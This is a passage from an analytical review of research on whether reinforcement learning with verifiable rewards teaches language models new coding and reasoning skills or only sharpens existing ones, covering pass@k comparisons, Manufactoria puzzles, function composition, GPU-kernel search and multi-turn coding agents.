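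The starting model also affects results at large k. In mathematics, Wen and colleagues found that RL from a base model produced a lasting lead on AIME by their measure, but they found no distinct lead at large k for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from a distilled model. They suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what RL with answer-based rewards could add. The two runs also differed in model size and training data, so this explanation is only plausible, but it is a reason not to generalise from distilled models to base models. Their positive results in code all come from distilled models.

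### When a rise in coverage counts as sharpening

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of RL on GSM8K. Between the first and last checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that RL only sharpened the model, even though coverage increased.

The rise they measured in pass@256 is small, from 121 to 124 of 128 problems solved. Their first checkpoint is also from step 200 of RL, so the comparison misses anything the model gained or lost before then. Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve within the first 20 steps of a different run.

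Bangera and Gupta rest their conclusion partly on the 94.5%, which shows that the model could already solve nearly everything at the first checkpoint. That is reasonable, but the test therefore left room for at most seven gains. As further evidence, they inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 checkpoints for the main type of error, so the model's internal representation of these mistakes hardly changed. But a model could learn a new way to solve a problem without representing arithmetic mistakes any better, so this finding doesn't rule out expansion.

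Yue et al. and Verma treat falling coverage as a sign of sharpening, while Bangera and Gupta reach the same conclusion when coverage rises. Each reading may be defensible on its own evidence. But if both outcomes support sharpening, pass@k can't distinguish it from expansion. For the test to be useful, researchers have to state beforehand how many newly solved problems, at what number of attempts, would count as expansion.

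### What a fair coding comparison must hold fixed

The two models should differ only by RL with execution rewards. Their checkpoints should come from immediately before and after the coding stage, so that an earlier mathematics stage like AceReason's doesn't affect the result. Both models need the same prompt, sampling settings, and rules for extracting the program. The limit on response length should be high enough that neither model often reaches it, and researchers should report how often each one does.

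Both models should also be tested on the same problems, with the same number of attempts at each. The problems should be newer than the starting model's training data and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Every passing program should be checked with stricter tests than those used in training, and attempts used to select problems should be excluded from the final count. Evaluating the starting model twice would show how many gains and losses occur by chance.

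Published coding comparisons are also too small to detect modest effects. Suppose RL causes two problems to be lost for every one gained. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 problems that only one of the two models solves. About one problem in ten met that condition in the ProRL comparison on LiveCodeBench v5. At that rate, the test would need roughly 700 problems, more than twice as many as Wu and colleagues used.

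## Whether a model can learn to solve problems it never solved before

On public benchmarks, models trained with RL solve only a few problems that the starting model never solved, and these gains are hard to distinguish from luck. To avoid this difficulty, Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a benchmark of families of closely related coding problems. They trained a model only on a family where it had failed every attempt, so if RL only sharpens existing ability, the model should have kept failing.

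### The Manufactoria puzzles

Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of coloured marks. Sun and colleagues turned the factories into a small programming language with two main kinds of node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts robots that reach the end node and rejects those that loop forever or arrive at a node with no route for them.

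This program accepts any red-and-blue tape in which a blue is immediately followed by a red:

```
START start:
  NEXT s0
PULLER_RB s0:
  [R] s0
  [B] s1
PULLER_RB s1:
  [R] end
  [B] s1
END end
```

On the tape RBBR, node s0 removes the first red and keeps the robot at s0, then removes a blue and sends the robot to s1. Node s1 removes the second blue and keeps the robot there, because that blue could also start the pattern. It then removes the red and sends the robot to the end. On the tape RRB, the tape is empty when the robot reaches s1. The program has no route for an empty tape, so the factory rejects the robot.

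The program above is a very simple example from the HAS family, where the task is to build a factory that accepts tapes containing a given sequence, such as BRRR or GGRBB.

Sun and colleagues give three reasons to believe that these problems were absent from pretraining. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so the text syntax is new. They also wrote new puzzles instead of reusing the game's. Finally, they argue that with so few kinds of node available, the puzzles require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

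The first two reasons are convincing, but the third is weaker for HAS, which tests whether a model can apply a familiar idea in a new language. Searching for a sequence by tracking how much of it has matched so far is a standard computer science exercise, and Sun and colleagues compare the game to finite automata, the textbook name for machines that do this. The prompt also explains the whole language and includes an example.

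### From no successes to almost no failures

Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, with 742 HAS problems for training and 100 for testing. Before RL, the model's pass@128 was 0%. If that figure covers the 100 test problems, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence.

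Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. Sun and colleagues tried three reward schemes:

- With the full-pass reward alone, training went nowhere, because groups in which every rollout fails provide no signal.
- With the per-test reward alone, the average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.
- With about 100 steps of per-test reward followed by the full-pass reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so. It then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all of the test problems.

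The per-test reward probably stalled because a poor program can earn a good score. If the factory should reject the tape in half of the tests, a program that rejects every tape scores 0.5. Raising that score may require several changes at once, and making only some of them may not help. The full-pass reward gives partly correct programs nothing, so once a few correct programs appear, training reinforces only those.

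Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise "grokking". Other researchers coined the term for a model that memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. In DELTA, the score jumps on the training problems themselves, so the two phenomena are only loosely similar.

The model may have been improving during the long flat stretch. If 1 in 10,000 programs is correct, the 768 rollouts in a step contain a success about once every 13 steps. At 1 in 1,000, about half of the steps contain one. Each success makes later successes more likely, so the rate could grow for hundreds of steps before the increase became visible on a chart, without the model having a sudden insight.

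Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and abrupt rise when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS. They saw it again when they trained the Qwen model on REGEX, a family of problems about matching more general patterns, but performance on REGEX collapsed with further training.

The HAS result is expansion by the definitions used here. The model solved all 100 test problems after failing 128 times on each, and luck can't explain a change that large. One general method solves all the problems, though, so the result is convincing evidence of one new skill rather than 100 separate discoveries.

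Training also gave the model more attempts than the coverage test did. The roughly 550 steps before the rise contained about 422,000 rollouts, or 570 per training problem. The starting model might have produced a few correct programs with that many attempts, but it still wouldn't have solved 100 new problems reliably, which the model did after training.

### How close the starting model already was

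Sun and colleagues print one response from before RL and part of one from after it, both to the problem of accepting tapes that contain BRRR. The responses show how much of the solution the model already had before RL.

Before RL, the model announced that it would simulate a finite state machine. It listed sensible states for having seen B, then BR, then BRR. But its program rejected the tape at the first colour that didn't fit, so it would accept only tapes that begin with BRRR. The model had in effect solved a problem from START, an easier family that asks whether a tape begins with a given sequence. (The printed program also omits the keyword that marks each node as a puller, so it might not have run at all.)

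After RL, the model used the same plan and states. When a colour didn't fit, its program went back to the right earlier state and kept searching. Apart from the missing keywords and how they handle yellow and green, the two programs differ in where four branches lead.

A sceptic can reasonably say that the model had the main idea from the start and training only corrected the details. The comparison supports this, although it covers only one problem. It also suggests why the per-test reward helped, since correcting one branch may let a program pass a few more tests.

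Those who think reinforcement learning expands a model's ability can reply that new programs usually combine known parts. Few programmers invent a data structure or a control-flow construct, yet we still credit them with solving problems they couldn't solve before. The starting model had all the parts but failed to combine them correctly in 12,800 attempts.

The two sides agree about what happened here but disagree about how to describe it. The defender's description is more useful to someone who wants a working program, because a model that knows about finite state machines but can't write a working one is little help. But the HAS result provides almost no evidence about whether RL can produce ideas that pretraining didn't supply.

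The sceptic is also right that a per-test reward gives the model more information than the full-pass reward that Yue and colleagues examined, so DELTA doesn't contradict their measurements. But the extra information comes from running the same tests, and nobody shows the model a correct program. Both are execution rewards, so DELTA is still evidence against the claim that execution rewards only sharpen a model's ability.

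### When the first stage didn't help

The two-stage reward failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family in which the factory must add a sequence to the front of the tape. The per-test score rose a little and then levelled off, but the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

PREPEND is probably harder because painters can add colours only to the end of a tape. To put BR at the front, a factory has to paint it at the end and then move every original colour behind it. It also needs a stopping signal, such as a yellow marker painted first. A program with only part of this procedure will usually produce the wrong tape, so it may pass hardly any more tests than a program that does nothing useful. If so, the per-test reward does little to reinforce partial progress.

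Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the per-test stage with practice on easier families. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. With REGEX as the intermediate family, the model nearly mastered HAS. With COMPR, where the task is to check whether the colours represent a binary number above some threshold, its pass rate on HAS stayed low.

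The successful curriculum weakens the objection about per-test rewards, because these experiments used the full-pass reward by default. It seems that a model can also learn to solve HAS by training on a sequence of problems that it sometimes solves completely. But the sequence has to include the right problems. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves arithmetic. For most hard problems, nobody knows in advance which easier problems would help.

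Two methods shortened the plateau before the rise, but each had a drawback. Replaying up to three earlier successes when a problem came up again slowed the final convergence. Adding the failed tests to the model's response and letting it continue made training less stable.

### Transfer to new simulations

A skill learned in training would matter more if it carried over to other families of problems. Sun and colleagues tested whether it does, using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The model writes a Python function that takes a time and returns each ball's position, and the grader compares the function's output with that of a physics engine.

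They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 basic scenes, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The starting model sometimes solved these, so they used the full-pass reward from the beginning. The pass rate on training scenes stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300.

| Test scenes | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|
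| Same complications, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same complications, easy | 50–75% |
| Same complications, medium | 15–50% |
| Same complications, hard | under 10% |
| Two complications combined, basic | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near 0% |

The combined scenes are the most relevant to this dispute because the model had never trained on such combinations, such as a container that both rotated and moved, and solved almost none of them before RL. The results are averages over four runs and don't give the starting model's coverage at large k, so they are weaker evidence of expansion than the HAS result. Still, they show that training on complications separately can help a model write programs that handle them together.

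That differs from an earlier finding in mathematics, where *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but that the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that required two skills together. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a programmer can often put a module for moving walls beside one for gravity, while combining two mathematical techniques may require a new line of reasoning.

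The failure on new motion is harder to interpret. These scenes had special starting conditions that make a ball bounce back and forth in a repeating pattern. Sun and colleagues say that such motion requires discovering new invariants, but a fully correct simulator would still get the positions right, because the physics is the same. The trained model may have written simulators that work only for typical scenes. It may also have had trouble with the test format, which required positions at a list of times. Neither explanation would mean that RL can't teach a new idea.

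### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition under tighter control. The model had to predict what code does, so the experiment tests program writing only indirectly. They created 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by reordering or filtering characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

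In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned each function separately. It produced worked examples with the definitions available, then learned to reproduce those examples without them. In the second stage, it had to predict the output of expressions such as func_2(func_16(x)), given only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct solutions. They tested on functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage.

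| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised the model's accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%, although it had never trained on a chain longer than two.

Greater reliability on each function can't explain this. After RL on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If combining functions required no further skill, it should have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. The model had to learn to feed one function's result into the next. It learned this imperfectly, since 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% per function, which would give 51% on chains of three.

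Rejection fine-tuning, like RL, trained the model on its own successes, but RL did far better. Previous sections attributed the advantage of distillation to text from outside the model. Neither method had such text here, so it can't explain the difference. RL also makes failed attempts less probable, while rejection fine-tuning discards them, and this might explain part of the difference.

The rise from 5% to 30% on chains of three was in single-attempt accuracy, so it could still be sharpening. Yuan and colleagues' pass@k results are stronger evidence of a new skill. Training raised pass@k substantially on hard chains where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. On easy problems, the gap between the starting and trained models closed as k grew. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore make a new skill look like sharpening, which Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion".

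The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew the basic Countdown operations solved 35% of unseen three-step puzzles after RL on string functions alone. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown and found that the models could build expressions with structures absent from training. The models still did poorly on expressions whose second half contained most of the operations.

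Other experiments suggest that training has to include combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In mathematics, *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. This gain is sharpening, because the model trained on separate problems could already solve many of these chains.

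*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit that Yuan and colleagues didn't. It ran RL on chains of three to five small algebra problems. RL improved performance considerably if the earlier fine-tuning data included some chains of two problems. Otherwise RL had no effect, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

The difficulty of the training problems might reconcile the two results, which *Select and Improve* describes as being in tension. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on pairs of functions, where a model with no practice at combining functions still succeeds occasionally. *Select and Improve* ran it on longer chains, where such a model may never have succeeded. If so, both results, like the HAS experiments, show that RL can build a new skill only if training somehow rewards the first steps.

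### Starting from part of a solution

Mathematics problems usually have no equivalent of a per-test reward, because a final answer is either right or wrong. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model the beginning of a solution written by a person or another outside source. It uses the same Qwen model as the DELTA experiments, on problems the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

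For each problem, they look for the shortest opening of the written solution from which the model can finish at least once. Training then mixes equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The model is rewarded only for what it writes after the opening, so it never learns to reproduce the opening.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
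|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 53.0 |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 63.8 |
| RL on hard problems, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 60.1 |
| The same mixture, with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 48.1 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved, without openings at test time. HMMT is a mathematics contest that wasn't part of the training.

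In the first row, the starting model had failed 128 times on each hard problem, yet on a new test it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts, so the word "unsolvable" should be read with caution. This result also explains how so much improvement was possible in the second row without any help. On HAS, by contrast, the model never began to improve under RL with the full-pass reward alone.

The openings raised the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts by almost 10 points over plain RL. These were the training problems, so the model might have partly learned their answers. On HMMT, a fairer test, the openings added 3.7 points.

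Qu and colleagues also tested how practice with openings helps the model solve problems without them. When they told the model to continue from the opening without repeating or rephrasing any of it, the model did better on problems with openings but worse on the same problems without them. They conclude that going back over the opening lets the model connect the successful ending to steps it could have reached alone.

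Adding 1,000 easy problems to the training data cut single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training mostly improves performance on problems that already earn rewards, which slows progress on the rest. Interference could partly explain why RL on large, mixed coding datasets teaches models to solve so few new problems, though nobody has shown the same effect there. Pass@k training did worse than ordinary RL on these hard problems, and larger values of k made it worse still.

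POPE is weaker evidence than DELTA for what RL can discover alone, because the solution openings it gives as hints come from outside the model. Fine-tuning on the full solutions did much worse than RL, so the source of the text can't be the only thing that matters, though a sceptic could still call POPE a milder form of distillation. Qu and colleagues expect their method to fail when a model lacks the knowledge to use a hint.

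### RL against equally many plain attempts

In all of these experiments, training used far more attempts than the test of the starting model did. A stricter comparison would give both the same number. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for single problems in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They train a model while it works on one problem, to find one excellent solution. Their main runs trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps of 512 rollouts each. They compared the result with the best of the same number of independent attempts (25,600) by the starting model.

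The coding problems include GPU kernels, which are short programs that perform a calculation on a graphics processor. The reward is higher for faster kernels and zero for kernels that give wrong results. The table shows running times in microseconds for two past competitions, TriMul and MLA-Decode, on different processors.

| Task and processor | Best human entry | Best of 25,600 plain attempts | Best from RL |
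|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul, NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul, NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA-Decode, AMD MI300X | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

On the H100, RL found a TriMul kernel more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 plain attempts and about 15% faster than the best human entry. If solving TriMul means beating the best human, RL solved it and plain sampling didn't come close, even with far more attempts than in any of the coverage comparisons on code. On MLA-Decode, RL clearly beat plain sampling but not the best human.

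Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method differs from ordinary RL in two ways, so the advantage doesn't come from ordinary RL alone. First, their objective favours the best attempts by weighting each one in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward. If β is 20, an attempt with a reward of 1.1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 1.0. Second, new attempts can start from promising earlier solutions, so a kernel can improve over many rounds, whereas each plain attempt had to make all its improvements at once.

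Results in mathematics give some idea of how much reusing earlier solutions contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested problems that ask for the tightest possible bound on a mathematical quantity. On three of them, they compared RL with both plain sampling and OpenEvolve, a program that reuses earlier solutions without training the model, for the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve did better than plain sampling and worse than RL on two of the three. On the third, a problem posed by Erdős in 1955, it did worst, reaching 0.380965, compared with 0.380906 for plain sampling and 0.380876 for RL (lower is better). OpenEvolve is an imperfect control because its prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off.

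The untrained model beat the previous record of 0.380924 on the Erdős problem through repeated sampling alone. How much RL adds evidently depends on the problem, and among these examples it added the most on the TriMul kernels.

The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed the winning TriMul program and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries. It merged more of the complicated operations into single steps, though, so it spent less time moving data through memory. As with HAS, RL combined familiar techniques into a program that the untrained model didn't write in any of its attempts.

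## Whether the result differs for coding agents that act over many turns

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote one program per attempt and never saw the test results. A coding agent instead works over many turns. In each turn, it takes an action, such as opening a file, running a command or editing code, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Yue and colleagues suggested that such interaction might let RL exceed the limit they had found.

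The result may differ for agents because each turn brings new information. An error message can lead a model to a program that it would almost never have written from the problem description alone. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) roughly indicates the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 74.0% of them within 10 attempts as an agent, but needed 30 attempts to solve 73.8% under Agentless, a fixed procedure that locates the relevant code and then writes a repair. The agent version had also trained on 5,016 agent runs recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference can't be attributed to the added information alone.

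The other reason is that a long task requires many decisions in a row, so small gains in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 20% of steps, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt. If RL raises the share of mistakes the model repairs from a quarter to three quarters, the share of steps that end well rises from 85% to 95%.

| Steps in the task | Before RL, 1 attempt | Before RL, 256 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 256 attempts |
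|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | nearly 100% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 86% | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 60 | 0.006% | 1.5% | 4.6% | nearly 100% |

This improvement counts as sharpening on the 10-step task but would almost always count as expansion on the 60-step task, even though the model has only become better at something it already did. Wu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the boxnet puzzles. Agents might therefore show expansion more often simply because their tasks are longer.

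### A search agent tested on attempts and turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extend pass@k to agents with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. They estimate it with the usual pass@k formula, counting an attempt as correct only if it succeeds within T turns, so with T = 0 it is ordinary pass@k. Varying k and T separately shows whether an agent benefits from more attempts, more interaction or both.

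None of their tasks involves code. They used 100 mathematics problems without tools and 200 questions from HotPotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from two passages. Half of the HotPotQA questions were comparison questions, where the agent can look up two things independently. The other half were bridge questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, where the agent has to find the director before it can search for the nationality. The agent's only tool was a search over ten paragraphs per question.

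They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 other HotPotQA questions, rewarding exact answers, and a second copy by supervised fine-tuning on model-generated searches for the same questions. The table shows how many problems each model solved within 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotPotQA questions.

| Test problems (100 each) | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
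|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the RL model scored slightly worse with a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. The scores were level at about four attempts, and the RL model was 4 points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. They attribute this to the model's own exploration rather than the training data, because fine-tuning on the same questions gained three bridge questions and lost seven.

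The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. Only six bridge questions switched between solved and unsolved, five of them gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six would be gains about 11% of the time. Adding the comparison questions gives ten gains and two losses. At least ten gains would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so there is probably some real improvement. But the fine-tuned model solved five more mathematics problems than the starting model without being trained on any mathematics, so changes of this size can have little to do with the skill being trained. The result also depends on when training stopped. At step 850 of 1,000, the RL model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting model.

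If RL had taught the model to combine searches, its lead over the starting model on bridge questions should grow with T, the number of searches allowed. It did not. At 64 attempts, the lead was 6 points with no searches, 4 with one or two, 2 with three and 4 with five. Allowing a second search raised coverage by 9 points for both models, so extra turns let them answer questions that 64 attempts with a single search had not, but the RL model gained no more from those turns than the starting model did.

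Zhai and colleagues call the mechanism "reweighting", meaning that RL shifts probability towards strategies the starting model already used. On the five bridge questions that only the RL model solved, the starting model found a useful first passage but failed to use it to choose the right second search. These questions count as expansion at 64 attempts, but the starting model could easily solve them in a few hundred, which would make them sharpening, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of over 4%.

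### Programming with feedback from tests

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to five tasks, three of which involve code. In DeepCoder-MT, the model has up to 10 turns to solve a DeepCoder problem, revising its program after feedback from unit tests. In InterCode-SQL, it writes database queries, also with up to 10 turns, and in Terminal-Bench it completes tasks on a command line within 50. The other two tasks are calling software tools and crossing a grid.

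The most direct evidence that the result may differ for coding agents comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with their starting models at up to 128 attempts per problem. They report that the RL models stayed ahead as attempts increased, on both the coding tasks and the others. The pattern also held with two other RL algorithms, and on DeepCoder-MT with a distilled Llama model. In the single-turn Code-R1 comparison, by contrast, the starting model had overtaken the RL model by 128 attempts.

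The lead depends on how many turns the agent gets. The table gives the percentage of problems that GRPO-trained models and their starting models solved within eight attempts.

| Task and model | Starting model, a quarter of the turns | RL, a quarter of the turns | Starting model, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
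| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

On DeepCoder-MT, the larger RL model scores 11.3 points below its starting model with a quarter of the turns and 9.7 points above it with all ten. Each problem can be solved with one correct program, so a short limit doesn't make any of them impossible. RL seems to have made the model better at using feedback, but not at writing a correct program straight away.

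Eight attempts of ten turns each can include 80 submitted programs, compared with eight in the single-turn comparisons. Both models had the same limit, so the extra submissions don't explain the RL model's lead. But RL may have taught the model, among other things, to use repeated submissions better, by changing the program when a test fails instead of resubmitting nearly the same one.

RL can avoid the weakness with few turns. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns remained. The 8-billion-parameter model then solved 45.5% of DeepCoder-MT problems with a quarter of the turns and 66.8% with all of them, better than the starting model in both cases.

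### Better recovery from mistakes

To find out where the improvement comes from, Zhu and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version the same partly finished DeepCoder-MT attempts. They sampled 16 next programs from each model and ran them on the tests. The RL-trained model's programs scored better on average in only 46.8% of cases.

They then had a small model edit the program until it passed fewer tests, and repeated the comparison. Starting from these damaged programs, the RL model wrote the better next program in 67.3% of cases. It went on to solve the problem 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The damage was artificial, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. Still, the result fits the calculation at the start of this section, in which improving only the ability to repair mistakes greatly increases the chance of finishing a long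 task.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the starting model could produce each action but would rarely produce the whole sequence. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But for a whole successful attempt by the RL model, the log of the ratio of the attempt's probability under the RL model to its probability under the starting model reached about 228. For successful attempts by the starting model, it reached 26.

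A log ratio of 228, or a factor of about 10^99, doesn't mean the starting model was that many times less likely to solve the task. On average, any model gives its own outputs a higher log probability than another model does, and tiny differences per token add up over a long attempt. The chance of solving a task is the total probability of all attempts that would succeed, not just one. Pass@k measures that chance directly, so the curves up to 128 attempts are better evidence than the likelihoods.

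### Repairing issues in real repositories

Unlike a model solving a contest problem that fits on a page, an agent fixing a real issue first has to find the relevant code among many files. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 230 SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own runs, giving more weight to successful, varied and short ones. They then ran GRPO, mainly rewarding correct repairs but also giving smaller rewards for behaviour such as writing tests that catch incorrect repairs. As a control, they ran GRPO from the same fine-tuned model, rewarding only correctness.

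| Model | Solved on 1 attempt | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| After RL, correctness reward only | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| After RL, full reward | 43.0% | 60.7% |

RL raised the number of issues solved within eight attempts from 138 to 164 with the full reward, and to 153 with the correctness reward, which is closest to ordinary training on test results. In both cases, the RL model's lead over the fine-tuned model was larger at eight attempts than at one.

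Sharpening can also produce a lead that widens with more attempts. If RL raises the success rate on an issue from 3% to 10%, the gain is 7 points on one attempt but 35 points within eight, from 22% to 57%. Within 256 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve it. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, so a gain within eight attempts is very weak evidence about whether the starting model could have solved the issue.

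Another experiment by Mohsin and colleagues suggests that the untrained model could often have produced the new repairs. Before any training, they ran the model on all 500 issues with eight different opening instructions, each suggesting a different approach. It solved 305 of them (61.0%) at least once. With ordinary repeated sampling, the untrained model's coverage at eight attempts was about 48% on the same issues. Changing the instructions raised coverage by about as much as both stages of training did on the held-out issues. The runs didn't have identical budgets, so the match is only rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the new repairs came from RL.

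Mohsin and colleagues had also studied all 500 issues while designing their method, so the 270 test issues weren't entirely unseen. They therefore tested on other benchmarks too, and ran RL both with and without the fine-tuning stage. The figures are percentages of tasks solved within eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
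| SWE-PolyBench | 24.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 41.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.4 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| DeepSWE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training also improved results on SWE-PolyBench and SWE-bench Pro, so it helps beyond the benchmark it used. Some of the SWE-bench Pro gain may come from handling the agent software better, since 39.4% of the starting model's runs there had a formatting or context-length error, compared with 25.7% after fine-tuning. DeepSWE requires substantial new features in existing repositories, and the model fully solved none of its 113 tasks after either kind of training. RL on easier issues evidently didn't enable this model to solve them, at least in eight attempts.

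Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models over more attempts in *Agent-RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 817 software tasks. When the model failed a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a hint with a plan, an explanation of the error and the likely location of the fault, and the model tried again. Training then made successful attempts more likely relative to failed ones. On SWE-bench Verified, without hints at test time, the trained model solved 22.4% of issues on one attempt and 38.4% within 32 attempts. A version trained without the hinted attempts solved 19.8% and 34.2%.

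The advantage from hints grew from 2.6 points to 4.2, which suggests that hints helped the model find a wider range of repairs. The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show whether either had greater coverage than the starting model. Claude also supplied some of the training attempts, so part of the improvement could be distillation. The procedure was a simplified form of Agentless, with one stage for locating the fault and another for repairing it, so the result is weak evidence about agents that act over many turns.

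### Near misses on larger tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts for their company, Surge AI. The reward was the fraction of target tests passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke a test of existing behaviour. Before training, the model solved 26.5% of DeepSWE tasks on one attempt in their own test. After training, it solved 43.4%.

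Mehta and colleagues examined the starting model's 83 failed DeepSWE runs and found that most were near misses. The median failed run passed 86% of the target tests, and 59% of failed runs passed at least 80%. In 84% of failed runs, the agent broke none of the existing behaviour that the tests covered.

One task listed 20 requirements for a web-programming library. The starting model built almost the whole feature but defined two functions outside the object that should have contained them, so it passed only 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. In other pairs of runs, the starting model tested only the cases its program already handled, deleted something it should have kept, or checked its answer against its own mistaken assumption. Mehta and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming.

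This fits sharpening well. A model that meets 19 requirements and misses the twentieth might well meet it on another attempt. The starting model solved 30 of the 113 tasks in Mehta and colleagues' own run and 35 on the public leaderboard, so some tasks that RL appeared to add may only have needed a second try.

But a high share of passed tests doesn't guarantee that another attempt would succeed. On the HAS puzzles, the starting model had the right general plan and still failed 12,800 times. A model that always misreads the same requirement can pass most of the tests on every attempt but never all of them. The examples also come from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they may not be typical of the remaining failures.

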